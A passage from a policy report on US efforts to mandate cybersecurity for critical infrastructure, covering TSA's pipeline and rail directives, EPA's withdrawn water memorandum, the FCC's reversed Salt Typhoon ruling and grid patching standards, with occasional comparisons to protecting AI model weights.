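| 27 May 2022 | TSA renews the first directive and gives companies 24 hours to report an incident, up from 12 |
| 21 July 2022 | TSA rewrites the second directive |
| 30 November 2022 | TSA gives advance notice of a permanent rule |
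| May and July 2023 | TSA renews both directives |
| May and July 2024 | TSA renews both directives |
| 7 November 2024 | TSA publishes the proposed permanent rule |
| 5 February 2025 | Public comments close |
| 3 May 2025 | Version 02F of the second directive takes effect |

Version 02F was still the latest TSA listed in January 2026, when it filed for approval to keep collecting the information that the directive requires. The first directive now matters less, because in May 2026 TSA's *Revision of Agency Information Collection Activity Under OMB Review* (2026) removed that directive's self-assessment of weaknesses from the agency's data collection. The companies had already completed it.

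### The 2022 rewrite

Oil and gas groups complained that the 2021 rules ignored differences in how pipelines run and use technology, according to ITPro's *TSA amends cyber security requirements for pipeline operators*. The complaint is plausible. For example, a company can easily meet a fixed deadline for updating software on office laptops, but it may have to stop a pump to update the machine that controls it.

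After consulting the industry and CISA, TSA (2022) replaced much of the second directive with performance-based requirements, which name the result and leave the method to the company. The general case for each style of rule comes later, but the pipeline version has four required results:

1. **Separation.** The control systems can keep running safely if an attacker gets into the office network, and the reverse.
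2. **Access.** Unauthorised people cannot get into critical systems.
3. **Monitoring.** The company continuously watches for threats and corrects anomalies.
4. **Updates.** The company patches critical systems in good time, starting with the greatest risks.

The first of these responds directly to the Colonial attack. If the company had been sure that its control systems were separate from its office computers, it might have kept the fuel moving.

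Each company then writes an implementation plan describing the measures it will use to achieve the results and when they will be in place. Once TSA approves the plan, it inspects the company against it. TSA says this gives both sides an agreed standard and takes the subjectivity out of inspections. Companies must also keep an incident response plan and a programme for testing their own defences, and report the test results to TSA each year.

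On the grid, an industry committee drafts one text for everyone, but each pipeline company writes the details of its own security plan and negotiates them with TSA. This works with 100 companies and would be much harder with 2,200. Outsiders cannot judge how demanding the rules are, because TSA treats the approved plans as sensitive security information and does not publish them.

Later versions have kept the structure. The 2023 renewal required companies to test at least two objectives of their incident response plans every year, as SecurityWeek reported. The 2024 renewal clarified who is responsible when a company shares a duty with a contractor. Dragos's (2025) summary of version 02F still includes monitoring, risk-based patching, the response plan and the assessment plan.

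### The railroads' challenge

TSA extended the same method to railroads in October 2022, when it issued a rail directive with similar requirements for implementation and assessment plans. Two American companies that operate as part of Canadian National (CN) later asked the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit to strike down the versions issued in May 2024, July 2024 and May 2025. In its opinion, reproduced in FindLaw's *Grand Trunk Corporation v. Transportation Security Administration*, the court thought that cost had largely prompted the suit. TSA estimated that its proposed permanent rule would cost freight railroads about $100 million a year, and they were already paying much of that to comply with the directives.

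CN argued that an emergency is sudden and unforeseen, like a fire or a flood. TSA itself called the cyber threat "ongoing", so CN thought the agency had no reason to skip public comment year after year. Two railroad associations made the same point in a supporting brief. According to Railway Age's *ASLRRA, AAR File Amicus Brief in Support of Railroads Suit Against TSA*, the associations accepted that TSA could use the power when it needed to act immediately, but said it had been regulating the industry's everyday security practices for several years. Nine states, led by South Carolina, also backed CN.

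On 21 August 2025 the court rejected every argument. On the main one, it held that the emergency power depends on whether the Administrator determines that immediate action is needed, and that the statute sets no limit on how long a threat can last. Presidents have kept other emergencies in force for decades, including one that began in 1979 over Iran. The judges also considered that TSA had revised each version in light of new intelligence, that the oversight board had repeatedly ratified them, and that courts traditionally defer to the executive on national security.

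CN also argued that TSA should have weighed the costs. The court disagreed because the clause about excessive costs refers only to "a regulation", while the emergency clause refers to "a regulation or security directive". It inferred that Congress had deliberately left directives out of the cost test. Third, CN argued that Congress had never given TSA power over railroads' computers. The court relied on the breadth of the 2001 law, which makes TSA responsible for "security in all modes of transportation" and requires it to plan for threats to transportation.

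Pipeline directives rely on the same clause, so the decision strengthens them too. But it binds only the courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, so a pipeline company based elsewhere could petition a different appeals court, which might interpret the clause more narrowly.

Future challengers may also quote the judges' view that directives were probably not the right way to run an elaborate compliance programme permanently. The judges thought the end of the comment period suggested a permanent rule was near, but that reasoning gets weaker the longer TSA goes without issuing one.

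In 2025 another appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, struck down a TSA requirement that airports physically screen their workers, because the agency had skipped public notice and comment, according to Cozen O'Connor's *Behind Closed Doors No More* (2025). TSA had imposed the requirement by amending airports' security programmes. Its general responsibility for transport security did not excuse it from the usual procedure, so its exemption in the pipeline and rail cases seems to rest mainly on the emergency clause.

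### The rule that has not arrived

When TSA announced the rewrite in July 2022, it also said it intended to begin a formal rulemaking. Coyle's chronology shows that TSA expected to publish a proposal in May 2023. TSA (2024) announced the proposal on 6 November 2024, about 18 months late and the day after a presidential election, so the final decision fell to a new administration.

The proposal largely turns the directives into a lasting regulation. It would cover about 293 companies: 115 pipeline operators, 73 freight railroads, 34 passenger railroads and transit agencies, and 71 bus operators. Bus operators would only have to report incidents. The others would need a security programme that TSA had approved, with three parts:

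- a yearly evaluation that compares the company's security with a target based on NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework
- a plan for reaching that target, with named people responsible
- a schedule of tests and audits, with independent assessors and an annual report

Pipeline companies would also have to appoint a physical security coordinator and report significant physical threats. TSA estimated the cost across all these industries at $2.14 billion over ten years.

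TSA also asked for views on several stricter ideas, including whether the executives and coordinators responsible for cybersecurity should undergo a government check covering terrorism links, immigration status and criminal history, and whether frontline pipeline workers should too. A regulator worried about insiders stealing secrets would have to consider similar checks. The railroads' associations were right that the emergency process gives companies no formal chance to comment on such questions.

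The Congressional Research Service reported on 26 June 2026 that the rule was still not final, and that President Trump's orders to reduce regulatory burdens could delay it or narrow its scope. DHS's *2026 Statement of Regulatory Priorities* (2026) did not include the pipeline rule among the three actions it listed for TSA in the fiscal year that ended in September, which covered remote applications for identity cards, drone flights and the vetting of transport workers. A final rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication, so even one published in December 2026 would not bind anyone until 2027.

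### Fast to start, easy to end

TSA moved much faster than the grid's regulators. Its first directive took effect about three weeks after the attack, while the grid's monitoring standard, CIP-015, will not bind anyone until more than five years after FERC ordered it. TSA could also fix its mistakes quickly. Within a year, it replaced the parts of the second directive that did not suit the industry, without waiting for a committee to draft and vote on a new text.

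An order can bind a company long before the company complies with it. Between 2021 and 2023, companies often had to revise and resubmit their plans several times before TSA approved them, because they were unsure what the agency wanted and how much detail to give. TSA resolved the confusion in one-to-one meetings, and by January 2026 it had approved plans for all the designated operators. A comment period might have exposed some of the confusion earlier, but it would have delayed the orders by months or more.

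Because TSA skipped the usual procedure, it could also impose the duties without first weighing their cost. In its 2026 filing, TSA estimated that the paperwork for the second directive takes the 100 operators about 80,000 hours a year, worth roughly $7.5 million. That is about $75,000 per company, which is small for firms of this size, but it excludes the cost of the security measures themselves.

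The directives look fragile on paper, because the Administrator can rescind one at any time or let it expire, which is much easier than repealing a final rule. It can also be hard to tell whether a directive is in force. The Seventh Circuit found no public record that the board had ratified the rail directive of May 2025, whose 90 days had already run out. The court assumed the board had ratified it, because DHS had published earlier ratifications months late and neither side had said otherwise.

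The pipeline directives have so far survived a change of administration. TSA issued the first ones under President Biden and put version 02F into effect under President Trump, in a year when the government was trying to cut regulation. One likely reason is that companies had already built their security programmes around the directives, so dropping them now would save less than avoiding them in 2021 would have. Another is that the 2022 rewrite removed the industry's main objection.

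Easy renewal probably also helps explain why the permanent rule is so late. An agency that can keep its requirements in force with a short annual order has little reason to finish a long and contested rulemaking. TSA can also use these orders for matters that are hard to see as emergencies. Since January 2026, for example, the requirements for rail and transit companies have included a security check for any cybersecurity coordinator who is not a US citizen, according to PolicyRisk's *TSA Seeks Feedback on Bus and Train Cyber Security Reporting* (2026). TSA expected this to affect nine companies or fewer each year. The check may be sensible, but it is unclear why it could not have waited for public comment.

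Congress could have limited the number of renewals, or required TSA to propose a permanent rule within a fixed time of the first order. Both options are worth considering for any similar power. A hard limit is risky because the duty disappears if the agency misses the deadline, much as the chemical security rules lapsed in 2023. A safer design might let the orders continue but require the agency to explain publicly, at each renewal, why it has not finished the rule.

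### The conditions for an emergency order

TSA's emergency orders depended most on a statute already in place. In 2001, nearly twenty years before the Colonial attack, Congress made TSA responsible for the security of all transport and gave it an emergency procedure in the same law. Both parts mattered in court. The broad responsibility let TSA regulate computers, which the law did not mention, and the emergency clause excused it from public comment. In November 2024 testimony, TSA (2024) described its powers in this area as "unique", and few other agencies could have done the same as quickly.

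TSA also knew which companies to regulate. Congress had told it in 2007 to concentrate on the 100 most critical operators, and its staff had been visiting pipeline companies since 2003. Although the visits had not produced enforceable standards, they had given TSA a working relationship with the companies. The agency had little experience enforcing computer security on pipelines, but it could draw on CISA for technical advice and on the Departments of Energy and Transportation for knowledge of the industry.

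TSA had held the emergency power since 2001 and had heard repeated calls for mandatory rules, yet it issued none for pipeline cybersecurity until after the Colonial attack, when millions of people had seen the queues for petrol. The clause requires only a determination that action is needed immediately, not a disaster. In practice, the disaster probably made that determination much easier to defend to the industry and to the officials on the oversight board.

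Finally, the existing power suited the attack, because Colonial was a transport company and the attack interrupted transport. The directives therefore aim to prevent "disruption and degradation". Their access controls and monitoring would also hinder a thief, but none of the four required results is about keeping information secret. An agency could issue emergency orders in this way after a theft of model weights only if Congress had already passed a clause that covered AI developers and treated theft as a harm.

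## Reading a new duty into an old law: the withdrawn water rule

In 2023 EPA tried to impose security requirements on water systems without a new statute, regulation or emergency power. On 3 March it issued an interpretive memorandum telling states that existing rules required them to check the security of water systems' computers during routine inspections. Three states sued, a federal appeals court suspended the memorandum in July, and EPA withdrew it in October.

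### The inspection EPA wanted to use

The Safe Drinking Water Act, the main federal law protecting public water supplies, covers about 143,000 systems, from city utilities to campgrounds with their own wells. EPA sets the rules and the states do most of the enforcement, which includes sanitary surveys, on-site inspections every three to five years. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity of the Municipal Water Sector* (2025) explains that inspectors look at a system's source, treatment, pipes, storage and pumps, and at how its staff monitor the water and manage the operation.

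Computers now run much of the equipment in water systems. In 2021 officials in Oldsmar, Florida, reported that a hacker had tried to add dangerous amounts of lye to the town's water. EPA's regulations required inspectors to review a system's "equipment" and "operation", and the agency interpreted those words to include the security of the computers that control pumps and chemical doses.

EPA addressed the memorandum to the states, not the utilities. A state could add cybersecurity to its surveys or review it through another programme. If an inspector found a serious weakness, the state would have to make the utility fix it. A state that refused risked losing federal money and control of its drinking water programme, according to a legal summary by Kozol (2023). EPA therefore relied on state officials to enforce a duty that many of them did not believe existed.

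### Petition, stay and withdrawal

On 17 April 2023, Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa asked the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit to strike down the memorandum. The next day the American Water Works Association, which represents water utilities, called EPA's approach "legally flawed" and said it would seek to join the case (AWWA 2023). It did so along with the National Rural Water Association, which represents small water systems.

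The two associations then asked the court for a stay, an order suspending the memorandum while the case continued. The Eighth Circuit granted it on 12 July in a single sentence (*Order*, 2023). Courts normally grant a stay only if the challengers have a fair chance of winning, so the order was a bad sign for EPA, but the judges gave no reasons, so nobody outside the court knows which argument persuaded them.

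The states and the associations filed their full briefs later that month. On 11 October EPA withdrew the memorandum. *Withdrawal of Cybersecurity Memorandum of March 3, 2023* (Fox, 2023), written by the agency's head of water policy, gave the litigation as the reason and asked states to keep reviewing cybersecurity voluntarily. The court never ruled on the merits, so the case set no precedent on whether an agency can create a security duty in this way.

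### The arguments

The challengers' main procedural argument was that EPA had made a new rule and called it an interpretation to avoid notice and comment. In their petition, quoted by the law firm Mitchell Williams, the states pointed out that EPA's 2019 guidance on surveys did not contain the words "cybersecurity" or "internet". EPA answered that it was only clarifying regulations already in force. It invited comments only after publishing the memorandum.

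This was probably the challengers' best argument. If the duty had existed all along, EPA would have had to explain why it had not enforced the duty before. Michael Blumenthal, an environmental lawyer, thought EPA appeared to have broken the law on rulemaking, according to McGlinchey Stafford's *A Republican-Led Lawsuit Threatens Critical US Cyber Protections*.

They also argued that EPA had gone beyond the statute. Congress had dealt with water systems' computers directly in the America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018, which required systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their own risks and made this voluntary for smaller ones. The water associations inferred that Congress wanted EPA to help small systems, not regulate them. According to *State Lawsuit Over New Cyber Rule Tees Up Legality of Federal Policy* (2023), an analysis by the law firm Wiley, the states added that Congress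 was still considering what to do about cybersecurity, which suggested that it had not already given EPA the power.

EPA argued that cyberattacks can contaminate drinking water, so an inspection meant to keep water safe has to consider them. This was sensible as policy, since a hacker who changes a chemical dose can do as much harm as a broken pump. The legal argument was weaker, because courts are reluctant to read a general word as granting a power that Congress has addressed separately and limited. EPA's later review also supports the challengers. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Hinchman, 2026), testimony for Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, reported that EPA had identified "significant limitations" in its authority to fill the gaps in water cybersecurity.

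The cost argument was meant for voters as well as judges. ASDWA's *Legal Petition for Review Filed by Three State Attorney Generals* (2023) reported that Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said the federal government was "hurting Iowa's small towns" by raising their water bills. Cost alone does not make a rule unlawful, but the associations tied it to the statute by arguing that Congress had exempted small systems because it knew they could not afford such duties.

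EPA offered training, expert consultations, risk assessments and help with funding, but on a small scale. It assessed the cybersecurity of only 191 water and wastewater systems between 2023 and March 2024, according to figures the Congressional Research Service cites.

The states also said their inspectors lacked the skill to judge computer security, and that a visit every few years would miss new threats. EPA had partly anticipated this problem by letting states rely on an assessment by the utility itself or an outside expert. The objection also seems overstated for the most basic failures. EPA later found water systems that had never changed default passwords, gave all staff one login, or let former employees keep their access, and an inspector needs no security expertise to ask about those. But someone trained to inspect wells and pumps is unlikely to be good at finding a skilled attacker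 inside a control network.

The utilities also worried that state public-records laws might let anyone request an inspector's list of a utility's weaknesses. AMWA, which represents large public water utilities, opposed the memorandum partly for this reason. Congress had shared the concern in 2018, when it required utilities to certify to EPA that they had done their assessments but did not require them to hand the assessments over. A regulator that collected security assessments from AI developers would face the same problem, because the files would be useful to anyone planning to steal model weights.

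### After *Loper Bright*

In June 2024, eight months after the withdrawal, the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Fishing companies had challenged a federal rule that made them pay for government-required observers on their boats. Since 1984, under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute even if they would have read it differently. The Court ended that practice, so judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they can still give weight to an agency's expertise.

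The end of *Chevron* deference in *Loper Bright* matters less for an interpretive memorandum than it might seem. Courts had rarely given such informal documents *Chevron* deference, because a 2001 Supreme Court decision had largely reserved it for rules made through more formal procedures. EPA was interpreting its own regulations as well as the statute, and a separate doctrine governs deference to an agency's reading of its own regulations. The Court narrowed that doctrine in 2019 but did not overrule it in *Loper Bright*.

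*Loper Bright* makes it harder for EPA to impose the same duty through notice and comment. Before that 2024 decision, EPA could have asked the courts to defer to its view that the Safe Drinking Water Act allowed the duty. Now notice and comment would resolve only the complaint about procedure. EPA would still have to persuade judges, without special deference, that a law about safe drinking water lets it regulate the computers of systems that Congress exempted in 2018.

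*Loper Bright* leaves an agency more room where Congress has explicitly given it a judgement to make. TSA's emergency clause is an example, and the Seventh Circuit upheld the rail directives more than a year after that decision. An agency relying only on a broad purpose and general wording is in a much weaker position.

### What binds water systems in December 2026

The main federal security duty is still section 1433 of the Safe Drinking Water Act, which dates from 2018. It covers almost 9,600 community water systems, which serve the same residents all year. These are about 19 per cent of all community systems but serve almost 93 per cent of the people who use one. Each must assess its risks (including the security of its computers), write an emergency plan, certify to EPA that it has done both, and review the work every five years.

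The law names no security control that a utility must adopt, so a utility can comply with it and still be easy to hack. Many do not comply. In 2024 EPA said that more than 70 per cent of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic requirements of section 1433. EPA did not give the number of inspections, and it may have picked systems it already suspected of violations. Between 2020 and 2024 EPA took at least 100 enforcement actions under the section.

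Wastewater systems and smaller drinking water systems have no federal duty to assess their cybersecurity. As proposed, the pending federal rule on reporting cyber incidents would cover water systems serving more than 3,300 people but would not require them to prevent an attack.

States can go further under their own laws. New Jersey has required its larger public water systems to have cybersecurity programmes since 2017. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Cyber Threats Put Water Systems at Risk* (September 2026) found that some states were strengthening water cybersecurity as federal attention grew, while local utilities still struggled.

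That attention followed a wave of attacks that began in late July 2026. Hackers attacked at least 30 water systems in 12 states, according to *‘Frightening’ cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations* (Willson, 2026). In Braham, Minnesota, a city of fewer than 2,000 people, they shut down the control system for the treatment plant and well, and officials asked residents to save water until the system was restored hours later. Some experts linked the attacks to Iran. Michael Garcia, a former CISA policy official, said that basic controls known for decades would have addressed the weaknesses. By August nobody had reported a major drinking water safety problem from the attacks.

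On 10 August two Democratic senators, Adam Schiff and Amy Klobuchar, introduced the Water Cyber Shield Act. It would let EPA order utilities to fix weaknesses the agency identifies, and would require large utilities to undergo cybersecurity evaluations. Willson describes the bill as effectively a second attempt at the 2023 approach, this time with statutory authority. Shelley Moore Capito, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee responsible for water, called the attacks frightening but said utilities needed more resources.

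Her committee had already approved a water bill along those lines. WaterISAC's *Senate Committee Advances WRDA 2026 with New Cybersecurity Provisions for Water Systems* (2026) lists grants for reducing cyber weaknesses, money for training, and a report to Congress within three years, none of which would require a utility to secure its systems.

### A NERC for water

The American Water Works Association, which helped defeat the memorandum, also asked Congress for binding standards written by an industry-led body, according to Stanford FSI's *A Cyber Threat to U.S. Drinking Water*. A House bill introduced in April 2024 would have created such a body, the Water Risk and Resilience Organization, to write and enforce cybersecurity requirements for water and wastewater systems. EPA would have certified and overseen it, much as FERC does with NERC.

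The bill lapsed when that Congress ended, and its supporters introduced it again in April 2025 as H.R. 2594. The new version authorises $10 million to support the organisation, up from $5 million. The House referred it to two committees, and it was still in committee in the summer of 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2594 (119th) Congressional Activities*. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse again.

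The grid model may not transfer well to water. The Congressional Research Service notes that a failure on the high-voltage grid can spread across several states, whereas most water systems serve one community and are not connected to their neighbours. A careful water utility therefore has less to fear from a careless one, which removes one of the main reasons power companies wanted binding rules. Even if the new body covered only the 9,600 larger community systems, it would have roughly five times as many organisations to check as NERC does. NERC also had decades of voluntary standards to build on.

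Still, the proposal would remove most of the legal objections to the memorandum, because it would give the duty a clear basis in statute and have people who run water systems write the rules. The industry's support is probably sincere, but it also let the associations oppose the only mandate on offer while favouring one that Congress has yet to vote on.

### The conditions this route lacked

EPA lacked a clear grant of power like those behind the grid standards and the pipeline directives. It had two general words in its own regulations and a more recent statute that addressed water systems' computers but did not impose the duty EPA wanted.

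It also needed the states' cooperation. TSA inspects pipeline companies itself, but EPA depended on state inspectors. In *EPA Withdraws Memorandum Requiring Cybersecurity Assessments in Sanitary Surveys*, ASDWA, the association of state drinking water regulators, praised EPA for "demonstrating leadership" by withdrawing the memorandum.

EPA could not easily have compromised by revising its memorandum, the way TSA revised its second pipeline directive. Every threshold, exemption or deadline it added to satisfy the utilities would have made the memorandum look more like a new rule, and so strengthened the case against it.

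Finally, EPA acted without a disaster that might have made its memorandum harder to oppose. There had been alarming reports, such as the one from Oldsmar, but nothing like the petrol queues of 2021. A disaster probably would not have saved the memorandum, because public alarm does not change what a statute allows. It could have pushed Congress to give EPA the authority it lacked, although the attacks of 2026 had not done so by the time the Senate bill appeared.

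An agency that tried the same approach with AI developers would have even less to build on. EPA had inspectors who already visited water systems under binding rules, but no federal agency routinely inspects AI developers' security, so none has an inspection program it could reinterpret to cover the theft of model weights.

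## The 2023 federal strategy for mandatory baselines and the retreat from 2025

EPA's water memorandum was part of a wider plan. In March 2023 the Biden administration made binding security requirements for critical infrastructure a national goal, and several agencies tried to write them. Much of that work was unfinished when President Trump, who viewed regulation differently, returned to office in January 2025.

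### The argument for minimum requirements

In its *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023), the White House credited voluntary measures with "meaningful improvements" but concluded that the lack of mandatory ones had led to "inadequate and inconsistent outcomes". It argued that the market often penalises owners who invest in preventing attacks, because they have higher costs than rivals who do not. Officials feared that companies would be "trapped in a competition to underspend their peers". A rule that binds every competitor removes that disadvantage.

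Under the plan, agencies would set minimum requirements wherever existing law allowed, and the administration would ask Congress for new powers where it did not. The White House wanted performance-based rules that drew on NIST's framework and CISA's goals, which would have made much of that voluntary advice binding. It also told regulators to consult companies about cost, suggested using utility rates or the tax system to help pay, and promised to remove conflicts between overlapping rules.

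The White House argued that rules work best when regulators put them in place "well before a crisis", whereas the grid and pipeline mandates had both followed one. It also encouraged regulators to prioritize keeping essential services available, so its main concern was again outages. Its promise to look for gaps in federal authority over cloud companies was more relevant to AI developers, who often rely on those companies.

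### What the agencies attempted

| Sector | Measure | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Electric grid | Standards for monitoring inside networks | Finalised; FERC approved them in June 2025 and August 2026 |
| Pipelines and railroads | Emergency directives, then a permanent rule proposed in November 2024 | Directives survived a court challenge from railroads; permanent rule stalled |
| Water | EPA's 2023 memorandum | Withdrawn in October 2023 after a court suspended it |
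| Ports and ships | Coast Guard cybersecurity rule | Finalised in January 2025; took effect that July |
| Hospitals | Stricter rule on securing patient records, proposed in January 2025 | Stalled until at least July 2027 |
| Telecoms | Ruling that carriers must secure their networks, with a proposed rule, January 2025 | Both withdrawn in November 2025 |
| Undersea cables | Mandatory security plans for cable operators | Finalised in 2025 |
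| Cloud computing | Duty to verify customers' identities | Dropped from the 2026 national strategy |
| All sectors | Reporting of serious cyber incidents, proposed in April 2024 | Final text went to the White House for review in October 2026 |

The measures that failed did so because the agencies responsible withdrew them or did not finish them. No court struck down any of these measures in a full ruling.

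The Coast Guard published its rule three days before the change of administration. The rule required ports and American ships to name a cybersecurity officer, train their staff, and submit a security plan by July 2027. It was final and was based on the 2002 maritime security statute, so the new administration could not simply drop it.

The Department of Health and Human Services started too late to have that protection. It proposed stricter rules for electronic patient records two weeks before the inauguration, and later removed the final rule from its current agenda. The EHR Association, a trade group for makers of electronic health record software, explains one industry objection in *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026). The proposal would have required encryption that met "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any, so a hospital could not be sure which standard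 an inspector would apply.

The federal incident reporting rule has been delayed but not abandoned. It would give companies 72 hours to report a serious incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. According to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, CISA missed Congress's October 2025 deadline for the final rule. It sent the text to the White House on 1 October 2026, and the review was still pending on 10 November. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

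### Salt Typhoon

In September 2024 the public learned that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group sponsored by the Chinese state, had broken into American telephone and internet companies. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates these companies, said at least eight had been breached in a campaign that reached dozens of countries. The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks* describes breaches at nearly all the major American carriers over several years. The targets included Donald Trump. The FBI later confirmed that the intruders had also copied information about the systems police use for wiretaps.

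Salt Typhoon was an espionage campaign in which calls still connected and customers had no reason to notice the intrusion, so it resembles a theft of model weights much more closely than the Colonial attack does.

The hackers used publicly known software flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, according to the FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025). *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reported that, about four years earlier, someone had warned the government that weaknesses in the national networks had created a "perilous" situation.

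### The January 2025 ruling

On 15 January 2025, five days before the inauguration, the FCC adopted a declaratory ruling, a formal statement of what existing law means. It took effect immediately, without public comment. The ruling interpreted the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA), which requires carriers to build their networks so that police with legal authority can tap them. Section 105 requires a carrier to ensure that any interception within its "switching premises", the sites where it routes calls, is lawfully authorised.

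The FCC reasoned in three steps:

1. If carriers may allow only authorised interceptions, they must prevent all others, including those by foreign spies.
2. An intruder can reach the switches through ordinary office systems or a supplier's account, so a carrier has to secure its whole network.
3. A carrier is therefore unlikely to comply without certain basic practices. These include changing default passwords, requiring a second proof of identity at login, limiting each employee's access to what the job requires, and fixing known flaws.

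The FCC also proposed a rule that would have required a much wider group, including broadcasters, cable systems and satellite companies, to write and follow security plans. It never published the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, so the comment period never began.

### The reversal

Three trade associations asked the FCC in February 2025 to rescind the ruling. In October they described voluntary steps carriers were taking, such as faster patching, access reviews and more sharing of threat information. On 20 November the commission voted 2–1 to rescind the ruling and drop the proposed rule. Brendan Carr, who had dissented in January, was by then its chairman. *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (2025) accepted that the government had to act against such attacks but objected to acting for the sake of appearances.

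The FCC's new majority made three legal arguments. It said the agency could enforce CALEA only through rules, and the ruling was not a rule. It read "switching premises" as covering only part of a carrier's network. And it noted that courts define interception as capturing a message while it is being sent, which excludes copying stored data. The third argument also applies to AI, because someone stealing model weights would most likely copy stored files, so a duty borrowed from wiretap law would not clearly cover the theft.

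These arguments were reasonable, and the ruling shared some of the weaknesses of EPA's memorandum. But they do not explain why the FCC also dropped the proposed rule. The majority wrote that notice and comment was the proper way to implement CALEA, and a rulemaking would have addressed the objections about enforcement and public input. A narrower text could have addressed the rest. Anna Gomez, the dissenting commissioner, made this point in her *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2025). Her colleagues had declined her proposal for a bipartisan rulemaking to refine the requirements. She also thought the January reading of section 105 was correct.

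The FCC majority's policy objections to the ruling partly conflict with the industry's. The FCC called the ruling vague because it did not tell carriers which weaknesses to fix first, and inflexible because it treated large and small carriers alike. The carriers' *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025), published by USTelecom, called it "prescriptive and counterproductive". A rule can be vague about carriers' overall duty and rigid about passwords, but the FCC could have corrected both faults by redrafting it.

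The main question was whether voluntary cooperation was enough. The FCC cited the carriers' new commitments as evidence that it worked. However, that evidence came largely from the carriers, and the same order acknowledged that attackers were still exploiting some of the weaknesses. The FCC also listed carriers' existing binding duties, including federal rules on disclosing serious incidents to investors and state laws on customer data. Gomez replied that none of these had addressed the weaknesses that Salt Typhoon exploited. She added that without a binding standard, nobody could say after the next breach which safeguards a carrier should have had.

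Congress has not filled the gap. In August 2026, *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that a House investigation had found three Chinese state-owned carriers kept equipment and data-centre space in the United States, and that one of their networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. In September, Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, introduced a telecoms security bill that would create voluntary best practices and an optional certification.

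### The Trump administration's reasons

On 31 January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to identify ten existing regulations for repeal for each new one. The order exempted regulations on national and homeland security, so it did not clearly block rules such as TSA's. In June 2025, he removed parts of a Biden order that would have required software suppliers to send the government proof that they developed their products securely. The White House said those requirements put compliance checklists ahead of real security investment.

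The administration published its full strategy on 6 March 2026, along with an order against cybercrime. The strategy is only seven pages long, according to Mayer Brown's *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy for America and Related Executive Order* (2026). In *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), the White House warned against reducing cyber defence to "a costly checklist" and promised to streamline regulations. EDUCAUSE's *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy*, written for universities' technology staff, found no new regulatory duties for its members in either document. The June 2026 order on advanced AI models was also voluntary.

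Analysts disagree about how much this changed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026) called the regulatory section one of the clearest departures from the 2023 strategy, and noted that the new strategy dropped a plan to make cloud companies verify their customers. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) judged that each of the strategy's six parts mirrored earlier policy. Both views have some merit, because the Biden White House had also promised to reduce duplication and compliance costs, but it had combined that promise with a demand for new mandates, which the 2026 strategy appears to have dropped.

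Duplication, one of the administration's reasons for the retreat, is a real problem. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*, by a consultant to the energy industry, describes how one incident at a utility can trigger reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the new reporting rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Duplication is a reason to merge rules where several apply, but a weak reason to leave water systems, or most of a carrier's network, without a minimum standard.

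Cost is a fair concern too, especially for small water systems, but it should be weighed against the cost of attacks. The complaint that companies comply instead of improving their security has some support from the grid, where auditors mostly examine records. It is less convincing for telecoms, because the attackers used known flaws and avoidable weaknesses, many of which a short checklist of passwords, logins and patches would have covered. A skilled state hacking group might have found another way in, but it would have had to work harder.

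### How far the retreat went

"Retreat" describes the telecoms reversal, the hospital rule, the software requirements and the loss of interest in asking Congress for more mandates, but it is a poor description of federal policy as a whole. Under President Trump, TSA renewed its pipeline and rail directives, the Coast Guard rule took effect and FERC approved stricter grid standards. The FCC itself adopted the undersea cable rule in 2025, after taking public comment. The reporting rule could still add a duty across every sector, although many companies asked for a narrower version. Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, thought meetings in June offered clues to how CISA might change the rule.

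Some of the failures also began before 2025, including the lapse of the chemical security law and the delay to TSA's permanent rule. Because agencies issued some proposals in the last weeks of the Biden administration, the next administration could easily shelve them.

Most of the measures that lasted were based on an explicit statute. When the FCC reversed course, it said it preferred requirements with "clear legal authority" that target specific adversaries and threats. A duty to protect model weights from foreign spies would be targeted in that way, but it would probably not meet the preference for clear authority, because no existing statute clearly gives an agency the power to impose it.

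## Writing the requirement: named controls or required results

An agency with clear legal power still has to decide what its rule will require companies to do. The new FCC majority found the telecoms ruling vague, while the carriers found it prescriptive. Any security rule risks being too vague, too prescriptive, or sometimes both.

TSA's pipeline directives have used both prescriptive requirements, which specify the control, and performance-based ones, which specify the result. Risk-tiered requirements are stricter where a failure would do more harm, but drafters still have to choose between controls and results within each tier.

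### Patches at least every 35 days

Software suppliers issue patches to fix weaknesses that an attacker could use. NERC's *CIP-007-6* sets a schedule for dealing with them on the grid's high-impact and medium-impact systems:

1. The utility lists the sources it will watch for new security patches.
2. At least once every 35 days, it works out which of the new patches apply to its systems.
3. Within 35 days of that evaluation, it installs each applicable patch or writes a dated plan for reducing the risk.
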